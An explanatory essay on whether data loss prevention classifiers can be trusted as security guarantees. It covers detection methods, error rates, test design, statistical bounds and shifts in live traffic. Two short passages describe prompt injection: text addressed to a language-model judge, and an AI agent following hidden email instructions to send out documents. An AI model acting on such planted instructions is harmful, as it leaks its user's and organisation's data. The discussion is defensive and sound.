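# Whether a Data Loss Prevention Classifier Can Be Treated as a Security Guarantee

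## What a data loss prevention classifier decides, and what a guarantee would mean

Data loss prevention (DLP) is the tools and rules that organisations use to find sensitive data and stop it going where it should not. The data may be customers' card numbers, patient records, unreleased accounts, source code or passwords. DLP software runs on mail gateways and other points where traffic leaves a network, on employees' laptops, where it can stop copying or printing, and inside cloud services that store and share files. Most products still rely heavily on hand-written rules, but many now add a classifier, a trained model that scores content for sensitivity, and a threshold that turns the score into "block" or "release".

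An organisation that installs a classifier has to decide how far to trust its decision to release a message. It could treat the classifier as a filter that catches most mistakes, or as a security guarantee, meaning a property that holds for every input, including hostile ones, as long as stated assumptions hold. The second option requires much more trust, and it is hard to choose between them without knowing what the software does to a message.

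### One email on its way out

Suppose a payroll clerk at an engineering firm emails an outside accountant a spreadsheet of 300 employees' names, salaries and Social Security numbers. When the clerk presses Send, the firm's mail server passes the message to the DLP software, which holds it during inspection. This step, called interception, covers only the traffic that the firm routes through the software. If the clerk uploads the same file to a personal webmail account from a home computer, the software never receives it.

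The software then extracts text from the subject line, the body and the attachment, and some products also run character recognition on images. It can't score the contents of a file it can't open. Microsoft warns that the trainable classifiers in Purview, its suite of data protection tools, work only on unencrypted items. If the clerk had put a password on the spreadsheet, the firm would have needed a separate rule for unreadable files.

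The next step, detection, produces a score. Google's Sensitive Data Protection, a cloud service that scans text for chosen types of data, uses five levels, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Google's *InfoTypes and infoType detectors* gives examples. The string "SSN 222-22-2222" gets the top level as a Social Security number because the format is right and a label stands beside it. The string "999-99-9999" gets the bottom level because no Social Security number starts with a 9 and there is no label nearby. The clerk's spreadsheet would presumably score high if the column header were "SSN", and perhaps lower if it were "Ref".

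The firm chooses the threshold. By default, Google's service returns findings rated "possible" or higher. Google's *Match likelihood* explains that a higher minimum produces fewer false alarms but misses more data. An administrator can reverse the decision on the clerk's email by changing this setting, even if the email stays the same.

The last step is the action. The software can block the message, hold it for a human reviewer, redact the sensitive parts, warn the clerk and ask for confirmation, or release it. *SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for the prompts that employees send to AI chat systems. The filter blocks high-risk prompts, asks the user to confirm medium-risk ones, and replaces low-risk items with placeholders. For the payroll email, a hold seems sensible because the accountant may well be entitled to the file. That depends on a contract or a list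 of approved recipients, so a score for the spreadsheet's content cannot settle it.

### How the software detects sensitive content

Pattern matching looks for strings of a known shape, usually with a regular expression, a formal description such as "three digits, hyphen, two digits, hyphen, four digits". Products add further checks. To detect a card number, Google also tests the issuer's prefix, the length, the surrounding words and the checksum, a digit that the issuer calculates from the others. Microsoft's *Compare built-in versus custom sensitive information types* describes a similar method for Social Security numbers, in which a keyword within 300 characters of the match counts as extra evidence. A regular expression always produces the same result for the same string, but it tests only the string's shape, so it does not match a number that an employee has written out in words.

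Document fingerprinting software computes short codes from the files an organisation wants to protect, then searches outgoing content for the same codes. It can therefore recognise a copied passage or, as Microsoft describes its own version, a variation on a template, such as a completed copy of a standard form. Exact data match searches instead for specific values from the organisation's records. It would suit the payroll email well, because the firm already has a list of its employees' numbers. Both methods require someone to register the data beforehand. *Knowing when to use machine learning*, a guide from the DLP software maker Forcepoint, gives source code as the hard case, because developers change it constantly, which makes fingerprints difficult to maintain, and ready-made rules cannot distinguish a firm's own code from anyone else's.

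Vendors offer trained classifiers for that kind of content. An administrator supplies examples of what to protect and, usually, examples of what to leave alone, and the software learns to tell them apart. Forcepoint's *Machine learning* points out that new documents need only resemble the examples or cover a similar topic, so a classifier can recognise a marketing plan written this morning. Microsoft's *Create and retrain a trainable classifier* asks customers to test a new classifier on at least 200 items, including some less obvious ones. Microsoft supports custom classifiers only in English, and a customer who wants to improve a published one has to delete it and start again. A more serious limit is that nobody wrote the rule the model applies, so nobody can list in advance the documents it will get wrong.

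A language-model judge needs no training examples from the customer. The administrator writes a policy in ordinary language, for instance "block unreleased financial results unless the recipient is our auditor", and the software gives a large language model both the policy and the message to judge. The model can catch a paraphrase that no pattern would match and can take the recipient into account. Its verdict is still a learned judgement, and a small change of wording may alter it. The model also receives the message through the same channel as the policy, so a sender can include text addressed to the judge.

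Most products mix these methods, and Microsoft recommends combining trained classifiers with pattern rules for accuracy. How much each part contributes depends on the content. When Desai and colleagues switched off the pattern matching in SafeGPT, the share of sensitive prompts it caught on a test of personal data fell from 70% to 15%. Switching off either of its two components for judging context did not change that share. The test consisted largely of explicit identifiers, which are the easiest content to match with patterns, so the result does not carry over to strategy memos or design documents.

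### Misses and false blocks

Whatever the method, an inspected item ends up in one of four cells.

| | Classifier blocks | Classifier releases |
|---|---|---|
| Content is sensitive | Correct block | Miss |
| Content is harmless | False block | Correct release |

The miss rate is the share of the top row that falls under "releases". The false-block rate is the share of the bottom row that the classifier blocks or flags. Desai and colleagues ran a second test on business prompts from healthcare, finance and other settings, and their percentages imply 22 sensitive prompts and 28 harmless ones. SafeGPT missed 7 of the 22, a miss rate of 32%, and flagged 22 of the 28, a false-block rate of 79%. Desai and colleagues say it over-blocks deliberately, to protect intellectual property. But plain regular expressions also missed 7 sensitive prompts and flagged only 14 harmless ones, so SafeGPT's extra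 false blocks did not reduce the number of misses on this small test.

Makers more often report recall and precision. Recall is the share of sensitive items that the software finds, so it equals one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of its findings that are correct. It differs from the false-block rate because it doesn't count the harmless items that the software rightly ignored. In Google's example, a document contains ten street addresses, and the service reports five findings, four of them correct. Recall is therefore 4/10 and precision is 4/5.

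The error rate in this example also depends on what is counted. If the firm's policy is to block any document that contains an address, four correct findings are more than enough to block this one, so the document is not a miss. If the policy is to redact addresses and send the rest, six addresses are sent unredacted. An error rate therefore means little until its owner has said whether it counts strings, documents or messages.

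### Three claims that sound alike

A measured error rate describes a particular test. For example, "In March, the classifier released 20 of the 1,000 sensitive emails in our test set" describes how the classifier performed on those emails in that month.

A statistical guarantee also bounds the average error rate on data the organisation has not yet seen, provided that the new data is drawn in the same way as the test data. A statistician could write from the March result: "With 95% confidence, the classifier will release at most 3% of sensitive emails, as long as future emails come from the same mix as the test set." The bound accounts for chance in the selection of test emails. It does not guarantee that any particular email will be classified correctly, and it no longer holds if the mix changes, for example if the firm opens an office in Brazil and staff there write in Portuguese.

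A security guarantee applies to every case that meets its assumptions, not to a percentage of them. An example is "The gateway delivers no message from the payroll server to an address outside the approved list, whatever the message contains, as long as the gateway is the only way out and attackers cannot edit the list." A sender cannot get around this rule by rewriting the message. The guarantee fails only if one of its assumptions is false, and an auditor can check each assumption separately.

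The claim that a classifier "stops 98% of leaks" is different in kind from the claim that it "stops leaks", though it sounds like a weaker version of it. The 98% is an average over emails whose writers weren't trying to beat the classifier. Someone who wants to get a file out needs only one version that falls in the remaining 2%, or one unlike anything in the test, and may be able to keep trying until one goes through.

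The security guarantee is not better for every purpose. The approved-list rule doesn't check content, so if the clerk sends the accountant the wrong spreadsheet, the data leaks even though the rule holds. A classifier with a 3% bound might have caught the mistake. A bound on the average may be what a firm needs for such mistakes, since nobody is choosing the inputs to defeat the classifier. Specialists disagree about how much to rely on probabilistic defences alongside deterministic ones.

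*SafeGPT* blurs the difference between measured performance and a guarantee. Desai and colleagues write that their graduated actions maintain "strong security guarantees", and they report zero leakage in end-to-end testing, but 18 of 60 sensitive prompts got past the system in their main test of personal data. All of these results are measured error rates, mostly on synthetic prompts, and the team acknowledges that it did not test attempts to bypass the filter. The experiments therefore do not support a security guarantee, although they may be useful evidence about accidental leaks.

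### What the makers promise

The companies that sell or publish these tools are more careful. Forcepoint tells customers that its machine learning may produce both false positives and false negatives, and advises them to check whether fingerprinting or predefined policies would be enough before they turn to a learned classifier. It says people sometimes call the total fraction of both errors the system's "accuracy". That usage is unhelpful, since most statisticians would call it the error rate, and a single total doesn't show how many of the errors are false negatives. After training, Forcepoint's software estimates both kinds of error and gives the customer an accuracy level, which estimates performance but does not guarantee how the classifier will handle hostile content.

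Microsoft also acknowledges that Purview's detectors, both pattern-based and trained, sometimes flag harmless items as sensitive and sometimes miss sensitive ones. The warning for *Presidio*, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for finding and masking personal data, is more explicit. It states that "there is no guarantee that Presidio will find all sensitive information" and that users should employ additional systems and protections. One version of the warning attributes this to "automated detection mechanisms", while another version from Microsoft attributes it to trained machine-learning models. The broader wording seems more accurate, because Presidio also uses regular expressions and checksums, which miss things too.

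Google's position varies by product. For the DLP feature in its Workspace office suite, which covers Gmail, Google writes that "Content detectors do not guarantee detection of sensitive content" and mentions limitations with certain applications and file types. For Sensitive Data Protection, the closest equivalent is Google's explanation of the trade-off between recall and precision, along with its advice in the language support section that customers test the service on their own data to verify that it meets their requirements.

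These statements are good evidence that a buyer who treats a "release" from one of these detectors as a security guarantee is relying on something the maker has not offered. They do little to show that the classifiers work badly, because they contain no error rates and a company has legal reasons to disclaim perfection however good its product is.

### Where leaks come from

Whether that matters depends on who or what is trying to send the data. The most obvious source of leaks is accident. A clerk picks the wrong suggested address or attaches the wrong file. Desai and colleagues describe an engineer who is debugging a failed login and pastes an error report into an AI chat system without noticing that it includes a working access key. The pattern matcher catches the key and blocks the prompt, and the engineer replaces the key with a placeholder and continues. People who leak by accident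 do not adapt to the classifier, and most would welcome the interruption. Their messages also look much like last month's, so a statistical guarantee is most likely to hold for them.

A careless workaround begins when the system blocks a file, perhaps wrongly, and an employee with a deadline puts it in a password-protected archive, renames it or sends it from a personal account. The employee means no harm and may not think of it as a leak, but it counts as evasion because the employee changed the content or the route in response to the classifier's decision. False blocks make such workarounds more likely, so the two kinds of error in the table are not independent.

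A determined insider is willing to work at getting data out, such as a salesperson who is leaving for a competitor and wants to take the customer list. Insiders have legitimate access, often know which tools the firm uses, and can send harmless trial messages to learn what gets through. They can also move a few records a day in a form that resembles ordinary business.

Malware, or an AI agent that an attacker has manipulated, can do all of this without an employee's knowledge. Malware on a laptop can encrypt files before it sends them. An AI agent with access to a mailbox and a file store may read an incoming email that contains hidden instructions, follow them, and send out documents under its user's own permissions. The attacker behind either one can automate the attempts and produce rewritten versions of a document far faster than an employee could.

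## Measuring the error rate on a test set

Before a firm considers insiders or malware, it can measure how often a classifier makes mistakes on ordinary messages. It collects items whose correct classification people already know, runs the classifier on them, and counts the misses and false blocks. Choices about which items to collect, who labels them and what counts as one item can change the measured error rate by more than the difference between a good product and a mediocre one.

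### Deciding what counts as sensitive

Beaugnon and Chifflier, in *Machine Learning for Computer Security Detection Systems*, advise security administrators to start with the detection target, meaning the circumstances in which the system should raise an alert. For the payroll clerk's firm, that means deciding in writing how to label awkward cases, such as a list of employees that leaves out their salaries, or a single payslip that an employee is sending to a mortgage lender. If two colleagues would label these cases differently, the test will partly measure their disagreement.

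A classifier can score poorly because the test set's labels follow a different definition of sensitive data. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small open model that marks personal data and passwords in text. On SPY, a synthetic set of legal questions and medical consultations, its precision was 41% and its recall 80%. SPY's labels cover only the person asking, so correctly spotting anyone else's name counts as a false alarm. After further training on a tenth of SPY's training examples, both precision and recall were 96%. Some of that gain came from learning SPY's odd account numbers, but much of the rise in precision presumably came from learning to mark only the asker's data.

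### Drawing and labelling the sample

The best source of test items is the firm's own traffic. Beaugnon and Chifflier warn that public datasets may not match the detection target, may be out of date and may not resemble the data the system will process. Labelling the firm's traffic costs more but avoids most of these problems.

The choice of test set can greatly change the measured error rate. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tested the same OpenAI model on 32 public benchmarks. With no extra training, the model found 85% of the personal data in one synthetic collection, 82% in synthetic medical text and 49% in English financial documents. A vendor could truthfully quote any of these figures. Some of the misses are only boundary errors, because Uppala counted an item as found only if the model marked exactly the right characters.

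A random sample of outgoing mail is a good start, but it may contain very few sensitive items, so testers usually search for more. Searching for "SSN" or "account number" fills the test with items that have a label beside them, which makes them easier to detect. De Bourcy and colleagues found that their model's recall was 86% when the words before a value named its type, 71% when those words came afterwards, and 58% when there were none. For phone numbers, recall fell from 92% with a label in front to 32% with no label. Collecting items from the existing DLP system's alerts is worse, because the sample then excludes every sensitive item that system let through, and those are the items the firm most needs to count.

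Then people have to label the items. Ideally, two people work separately, and a third gives an opinion where they differ. Downloaded labels need checking too. *A Comparative Study of Light-weight Language Models for PII Masking* (2025) audited the English part of a public dataset of personal data and found 225 different tags. Some were duplicates, such as two tags for telephone numbers, and some were meaningless. Simple pattern checks found 1,150 further failures, and email addresses were the worst category.

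### Keeping the test out of the tuning

A classifier can memorise its training examples, so a high score on them is weak evidence of how it will perform on new mail. Testers therefore split the labelled items into one part for training, another for choosing settings, and a third that nobody uses until the end. For some analyses, *Surprise Masking* (2026), a paper on filtering private data, goes further and divides 10,000 validation records into separate sets for fitting, tuning, screening and interim checks. Its final results come from another 100,002 records.

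Information can cross these boundaries unnoticed. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) uses the term data snooping for cases where the learning process uses information that would not be available in practice. A random split would cause this at the payroll clerk's firm by putting March's salary spreadsheet in the training set and April's nearly identical one in the test set. Keeping all files from the same template or project on one side of the split avoids that. Software bugs are another cause. *Fine-Tuning Over Architectural Complexity* (2026) reports that processing errors in PIIBench, a large public collection, changed which records fell into its training, validation and test sets.

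A tool maker's own dataset is suspect for a related reason. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) compares open tools that find personal data so that software can replace it with placeholders. One of them, GLiNER Guard, found 87% of structured identifiers, such as passport numbers, in a Russian dataset from its makers and 71% in another team's. Beskorovainyi's rule is not to judge a tool by its makers' data.

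A firm also has to fix the threshold before the final test. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists "biased parameter selection" among ten recurring pitfalls. Suppose a firm has ten versions of a classifier with different settings, and each misses 1% of sensitive items. Any single version has about a 5% chance of missing none of 300 sensitive test items. If the firm tests all ten and keeps the best, the chance that at least one misses none is about 40%, assuming their errors are independent, even though that version is no better than the others.

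Beskorovainyi's final test is a good model of how to prevent this. Before running it, Beskorovainyi published the test documents, the decision rules, the run plan and a commitment to report the result whatever it was. Under the rules, a tool meets a target if the whole 95% confidence interval lies on the right side of it and fails if the whole interval lies on the wrong side. Otherwise, the verdict is "undetermined". This was the seventh test set, because each earlier one had exposed errors in Beskorovainyi's own tool, pii-roundtrip, and fixing them had turned that set into development data. The tool still failed one of its targets, for restoring Russian names from their placeholders, and Beskorovainyi reported the failure.

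### Test documents that contain the answer

Even a clean split between training and test documents cannot help if the documents contain the labels the classifier is supposed to predict. Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, built a test from 16,000 US diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks. Officials had given each cable one of seven classifications. The team treated "Unclassified" and "For Official Use Only" as non-sensitive (7,613 cables) and everything from "Limited Official Use" upwards as sensitive (8,387 cables).

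The team took the classification from each cable's record, but the text of the cables often gave it away as well. They removed three kinds of marking:

- Codes at the start of paragraphs, such as (C), (S), (U) and (SBU). "(C) The ambassador confirmed" became "The ambassador confirmed".
- Phrases that state the classification in the body, such as "is classified SECRET".
- Distribution notices, such as "Sensitive But Unclassified, Not for Internet Distribution".

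They kept related words in ordinary sentences, for example in a cable about nuclear confidentiality agreements. They also looked for banners with spaces between the letters and found none in their sample. As a final check, they listed the most distinctive words in each class and found no classification terms among them.

Zainab and colleagues report that one model, a logistic regression on word frequencies, had an accuracy of 99.0% on the raw cables and 86.26% on the cleaned set, so its error rate rose from 1% to nearly 14%. The cleaned set is also a selected and rebalanced sample, and the selection may account for part of the drop in accuracy, but the markings are a very plausible main cause. A DLP classifier that had learned to look for "(S)" would do well on memos that already carry a marking, which a one-line rule could catch, and badly on the rest. According to Zainab and colleagues,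 earlier studies of sensitive-text detection, including a 2011 study of text classification for DLP, describe no such cleaning.

BERT, an older language model that the team retrained for this task, had the highest accuracy on the cleaned cables, at 89.14%. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between missing sensitive cables and blocking harmless ones. BERT's recall on sensitive cables was 86.66%, so it missed about 13% of them, and its other scores imply that it would block about 8% of harmless ones. ELECTRA was less accurate overall but missed slightly fewer sensitive cables, so a firm that cares mainly about leaks would choose it over BERT.

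These figures may still overstate how well the models detect sensitive content. The median sensitive cable has 276 words and the median non-sensitive one has 64. Zainab and colleagues found that length alone predicts the class much less well than their models do, and conclude that the models must rely on content. That doesn't quite follow, since length could help a model without being enough by itself. They also call the labels uniquely reliable because trained officials assigned them. Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, give reason to doubt this. Their algorithms identified 90% of the classified cables in a collection of nearly a million from the 1970s, with under 11% false positives, and when they examined the errors they found many cables that officials had overclassified or underclassified. A classifier tested on such data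 is therefore sometimes marked wrong when it is right, and marked right when it repeats an official's mistake.

A later system does better on the same 16,000 cables. In *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification*, Zainab, Khan and colleagues (2026) combine several models that read the beginning and end of each cable, whereas BERT processed only the first 256 tokens (words or parts of words). They report 93.54% recall, so the system misses about 6.5% of sensitive cables. The improvement over BERT is probably real, but the exact figure deserves some caution. They tried several versions of the last component on the same cables and kept the only one that improved accuracy, F1 and recall together. They credit it with 1.5 points of recall, but in the run they used for significance testing it corrected 90 cables, enough for about 1.1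 points at most. They also mark an operating threshold of 0.295, chosen to reach 92% recall on the pooled test predictions. Choosing one threshold this way should bias the result very little with more than 8,000 sensitive cables, though it could matter with 200.

### Identifiers, pages and documents

Suppose a redaction tool catches 99% of identifiers and a document contains 20. If the errors are independent, the chance that the tool catches all 20 is 0.99 to the 20th power, or about 82%. So about 18% of such documents leak at least one identifier.

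*LeakageBench* (Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov, 2026) measured this gap on images of documents. Its dataset has 500 pages from public business files, mostly invoices, emails, letters and forms, with boxes drawn around 11,954 identifiers, about 24 per page. It counts 4,315 of these as critical because they name or locate a person or, like a policy number, could be used to look someone up. Most of the others are dates. The two annotators agreed almost perfectly on 50 pages that both labelled. However, their guidelines told them to leave doubtful cases unmarked, so a tool could lose precision for boxing a doubtful case but was not penalized for missing it.

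The team then ran 14 set-ups without training any of them on the pages. A tool matches an identifier if it draws a box that overlaps the annotator's box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the main results require at least 0.75. The identifier-level score is F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. This score ignores whether the tool named the right type of identifier. The page-level score is the share of pages with critical identifiers on which at least one critical identifier has no matching box of the right type.

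| Set-up | F1 per identifier (0.75 overlap) | Pages leaking (0.75 overlap) | Pages leaking (0.50 overlap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 0.304 | 96.8% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.5 with a code tool | 0.249 | 96.8% | 77.5% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.164 | 99.0% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 0.090 | 99.0% | 90.7% |
| Google's DLP service | 0.076 | 100% | 97.6% |

The code tool, which let OpenAI's GPT-5.5 crop and enlarge parts of a page, nearly tripled the model's F1 but reduced the share of pages that leaked by only about two percentage points. On pages that leaked, GPT-5.5 with the tool left more than five critical identifiers unmatched on average.

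However, this benchmark can count a name as leaked even when it is hidden. A box with twice the area of a name can cover it completely and still score only 0.5. When Vijaya Kumar and colleagues ignored the identifier's type and sorted the remaining failures of GPT-5.5 with the tool, 98.9% were boxes that overlapped the identifier but not closely enough, and under 1% were identifiers that no box touched. The overlapping boxes could have covered the identifier with a generous margin or left half a surname visible. Amazon's result is harder to excuse, because about 43% of its failures were identifiers that the text-recognition software had not read correctly or that the detector had missed. The 96.8% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a redacted page would expose someone, but it is good evidence that a rising score per identifier need not make many more pages safe.

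Beskorovainyi's test uses plain text, which avoids the problem of boxes. On 1,000 synthetic UK documents with about 26 values each, GLiNER Guard found 95.4% of structured identifiers and 88.9% of names, addresses and organisations. It left at least one whole value visible in 58.3% of the documents, and at least part of one in 83.5%. If misses were independent, those detection rates would imply that about 88% of documents had at least part of a value visible. The measured 83.5% is a little lower, probably because misses cluster in some documents. At least one whole value stayed visible in 38% of clean documents, compared with 86% of those with typos and unusual number formats.

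Low document-level error rates seem achievable. Beskorovainyi's own tool left a whole value visible in 0.2% of the same UK documents. But Beskorovainyi wrote the program that generates those documents and developed the tool on documents it had generated earlier, so the result may not carry over to anyone else's files.

All of this assumes that the tool redacts identifiers and sends the rest. If the firm blocks whole documents instead, a document with 20 identifiers gets out only if the tool misses all 20. The choice of unit can also change which model looks best. In *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd*, Dubniczky, Borsos and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 300 synthetic comments like those researchers leave in their papers' source files. GPT-5 assigned every label correctly on 82.7% of the comments and at least one on 91.7%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.0% and 93.3%. Dubniczky and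 colleagues treat the second score as the practical one because one correct label is enough to send a comment to a human reviewer.

### How much a count of misses can support

Suppose the firm has now run a careful test and found no misses among 300 sensitive items. The true miss rate may still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of testing *n* independent items without a miss is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the highest miss rate still reasonably compatible with the result. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a version for other confidence levels; at 99%, the 3 becomes about 4.6.

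| Misses | Sensitive items tested | Miss rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | below about 6% |
| 0 | 300 | below about 1% |
| 0 | 3,000 | below about 0.1% |
| 20 | 1,000 | about 1.3% to 3.1% |

The number of sensitive items needed rises quickly as the claimed miss rate falls. To support a claim that the miss rate is below 0.1%, the firm needs about 3,000 sensitive items with no misses, or about 4,700 with one miss. The last row uses a standard interval for proportions, and its upper end is close to the 3% bound in the earlier example of the March emails. Harmless items don't count towards these totals, but the firm can use the same method to bound the false-block rate by counting false blocks among harmless items.

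The firm needs separate counts for each type of data, because a low overall miss rate can hide a high rate for one type. Suppose the 1,000 items in the last row are 900 card numbers with 5 misses and 100 design documents with 15. The overall miss rate is 2%, but the classifier releases 15% of the design documents. Miss rates also varied by type in the test by Dubniczky and colleagues, where GPT-5 missed none of 50 credentials, 2 of 44 items of personal data and 4 of 42 network identifiers, with 3, 16 and 9 false alarms respectively. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, points out that the rule of three applies to subgroups too, so finding no misses in 50 credentials is compatible with a miss rate of almost 6%. The result for network identifiers is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 4% to 22%. A test with fifty items per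 type can reveal a terrible classifier, but it is too small to confirm that a classifier is good.

These calculations require independent test items, and near-duplicates are not independent. If a classifier recognises one copy of the payroll template, it will probably recognise the next 50. A common approximation divides the number of items by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the size of each group of similar items and *r* is the correlation between results within a group. Three hundred items in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, are equivalent to about 55 independent items. If the classifier misses none of the 300, the test therefore supports a miss rate below about 5.5%, rather than below 1%.

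The pii-roundtrip tool missed none of the 12,636 structured identifiers in the 1,000 UK documents. Treating each identifier as independent would give an upper limit of about 0.03% on the miss rate, but Beskorovainyi treats each document as the unit of evidence and gets 0.37%. Beskorovainyi calls the identifier results "close to circular", and even the 0.37% limit may be too low, since one program wrote all the documents and shares its identifier-checking code with the tool.

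Labelling errors cause a different problem, because a larger sample doesn't average them away. Suppose the test with 20 misses in 1,000 also included 10,000 items that the labellers marked as harmless. If 20 of those items (0.2%) were actually sensitive and the classifier released them too, the test would record them as correct releases. The true result would be 40 misses in 1,020, or 3.9%, which is outside the interval in the table.

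De Bourcy and colleagues found this problem in a public dataset of personal data, where many of their filter's apparent false alarms were real personal data that had been left unlabeled. A larger language model identified about 10,000 such cases, and human reviewers agreed with it on all 100 that they checked. Excluding those cases raised precision from 94.0% to 96.8% and F1 from 0.960 to 0.974. The team tried to review the apparent misses in the same way, but left those labels unchanged because the language model and the reviewers agreed only 85% of the time. The correction therefore covers only text that the filter flagged. A name that was neither labeled in the dataset nor flagged by the filter is not counted as a miss, so the reported recall of 98% may be too high.

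## Checking the test against live traffic

The bounds from a test hold only for items drawn in the same way as the test set. Live traffic always differs somewhat from the test set, which statisticians call distribution shift. This shift can make an estimate badly wrong even if every label and calculation is correct.

The mildest kind of change is in the proportions of each type of sensitive item. In the earlier example, a classifier missed 5 of 900 card numbers and 15 of 100 design documents, or 2% overall. Suppose the firm then wins a large engineering contract, and design documents grow to half of its sensitive mail. The same classifier now misses about 7.8% of sensitive items, although its miss rate for each type hasn't changed. A firm that kept separate counts for each type can predict the new overall rate with a weighted average of the miss rates.

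A weighted average doesn't help with new kinds of content, because the test set has no similar examples and the firm therefore has no miss rate to include for them. For example, a project that started last week has its own code name and vocabulary, and staff who used to email a file may start pasting parts of it into a chat window.

### The 2011 Hart study

*Text Classification for Data Loss Prevention* (Hart, Manadhata and Johnson, 2011), an early study of DLP classifiers, encountered this problem with harmless content. The researchers set out to build software that learns from examples what an organisation keeps secret, since nobody can describe all of it in rules. The work came from Symantec's research laboratory, and Symantec sold DLP software, so the figures are a vendor's own. The team assembled five collections, each with "secret" and public documents from one organisation.

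| Collection | "Secret" documents | Public documents |
|---|---|---|
| DynCorp, a military contractor | 23 leaked documents | Company website |
| Transcendental Meditation movement | 102 documents from senior officials | Two of the movement's websites |
| Mormon church | A private handbook, cut into 1,000-word pieces | Church website |
| Enron | 399 business emails | Former company website |
| Google | Posts from product blogs | Posts from public relations blogs |

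Their baseline was a linear support vector machine, the best of the standard classifiers they tried. It gives each word a weight, adds up the weights in a document, and labels the document secret if the total is high enough. When trained only on each organisation's own secret and public documents, it wrongly flagged a high share of texts that had nothing to do with the organisation.

The cause was the training data, which had no documents from outside the organisation to show how people normally use words such as "policy", "procedure" and "Afghanistan". Those words could therefore acquire a strong weight towards "secret". About 40% of the classifiers also leaned towards "secret" by default, so they tended to mislabel documents with few familiar words as secret. Testing the baseline only on the organisation's own documents would not have revealed the problem. In use, the baseline might have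 blocked many messages unrelated to the organisation's business.

Hart and colleagues fixed this in two steps. First, they added 10,000 Wikipedia articles to the training set as examples of harmless text, but kept the list of words the classifier could use unchanged. The classifier could then learn that "policy" is common everywhere, without learning thousands of irrelevant words. Second, they moved the decision boundary, because the extra harmless examples had made the classifier miss more secrets.

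In the second step, another classifier sorted documents into secret, public and unrelated. It used a new measurement, the share of a document's less common words that appear in no known secret document. For DynCorp, this share averaged 54% in secret documents and 96% in unrelated ones. The gap was much narrower for Enron, at 83% and 99%. Even so, the two-step design cut the overall rate of false blocks on unrelated documents to about zero. Across the five collections, it missed 1.6% of secret documents on average and falsely blocked 0.46% of the organisations' own public documents.

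These rates are impressive, and the repair for unrelated text looks sound, but the miss rate is weaker evidence. Even zero misses among DynCorp's 23 secret documents would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 12%, and Google's "secrets" were blog posts the company had published. The team lists "how well will it work in deployment?" as an open question and the first documents of a new project as a likely failure. Their second step probably makes that failure more likely, because a new project's vocabulary appears in no known secret document, so its first memo looks a lot like a Wikipedia article.

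Language models have not removed this difficulty. *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (2025) concludes from earlier work that they detect known types of personal data well but do poorly when sensitivity depends on the organisation's circumstances, unless someone supplies the context. For example, a message about Kestrel's timetable looks harmless unless the model has been given the information that "Kestrel" is the name of an unannounced merger.

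### Messier text

Familiar types of sensitive content can also appear in unfamiliar forms. In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) tested three personal-data detectors on 100 tidy synthetic texts and 560 messy ones, with typos, missing punctuation, abbreviations, slang or mixed English and Spanish. They scored each detector only on the types of data it supports.

| Detector | Recall, tidy | Recall, messy | Precision, tidy | Precision, messy |
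|---|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy, a trained model for names and places | 85.3% | 70.6% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Presidio, which adds fixed patterns to spaCy | 89.3% | 78.0% | 75.5% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model | 91.7% | 78.7% | 92.5% | 92.0% |

The miss rate at least doubled for all three, while precision barely changed. This matters because an administrator usually sees only what the software flags. About the same share of alerts would be correct on the messy text as on the tidy text, so the only visible change would be fewer alerts for the same amount of sensitive data. The administrator might take that as good news.

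Presidio's patterns found every Social Security number and IP address in both sets, but the messy templates seem to have changed only the words around these numbers, not the numbers themselves. When the value itself changed, as in "john at gmail dot com" or a phone number with an extension, the patterns failed. Zafar and Nowaczyk therefore go too far when they conclude that patterns eliminate the risk of missing such identifiers, however messy the text.

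Recall was worst for place names, at 46% to 47% on messy text for all three detectors. Some of these misses are artefacts of the test. The program that generated the texts invented towns such as "Kellieborough", and Qwen often included the town in a longer street address, which counted as a miss even though a redaction tool would have hidden the town. The 560 texts also come from only 56 templates, so they amount to far fewer than 560 independent tests. I expect larger current models to do better than a three-billion-parameter one, but Zafar and Nowaczyk did not test any.

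The software also could not read Qwen's output for 14 of the messy texts. These count as misses in the recall figures, but a firm can configure its DLP system to hold any message for which the detector returns no usable answer.

Ordinary editing changes the form of sensitive content too. An analyst may summarise a confidential report in three sentences or copy two paragraphs into a new proposal, without meaning to hide the source. *Data loss prevention based on text classification in controlled environments* points out that little research has measured how well classifiers handle such documents. Deliberate disguise is a harder problem and needs its own test.

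### New sources and languages

A change of dataset can have a larger effect than typos. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) compared Cisco's new detector of personal data with three others. Hsu and Berlin work for Cisco, so this is another vendor's test of its own product. For each detector and type of data, they chose the lowest threshold that falsely flagged no more than 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. They then measured recall on two synthetic collections, AI4Privacy and Nemotron.

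NVIDIA trained its detector on one part of Nemotron. On another part, the detector flagged 97.9% of the texts with Social Security numbers, compared with 49.4% in AI4Privacy. For card numbers, the figures were 99.7% and 68.5%. The threshold for each type was the same on both collections, so a customer who tested the detector on Nemotron would have had no warning of the lower rates on AI4Privacy. The consequences of a miss depend on the firm's policy. When the rival detectors missed an identifier, they had usually found it but given it the wrong type, so a rule that blocks every type would still have caught many of these texts.

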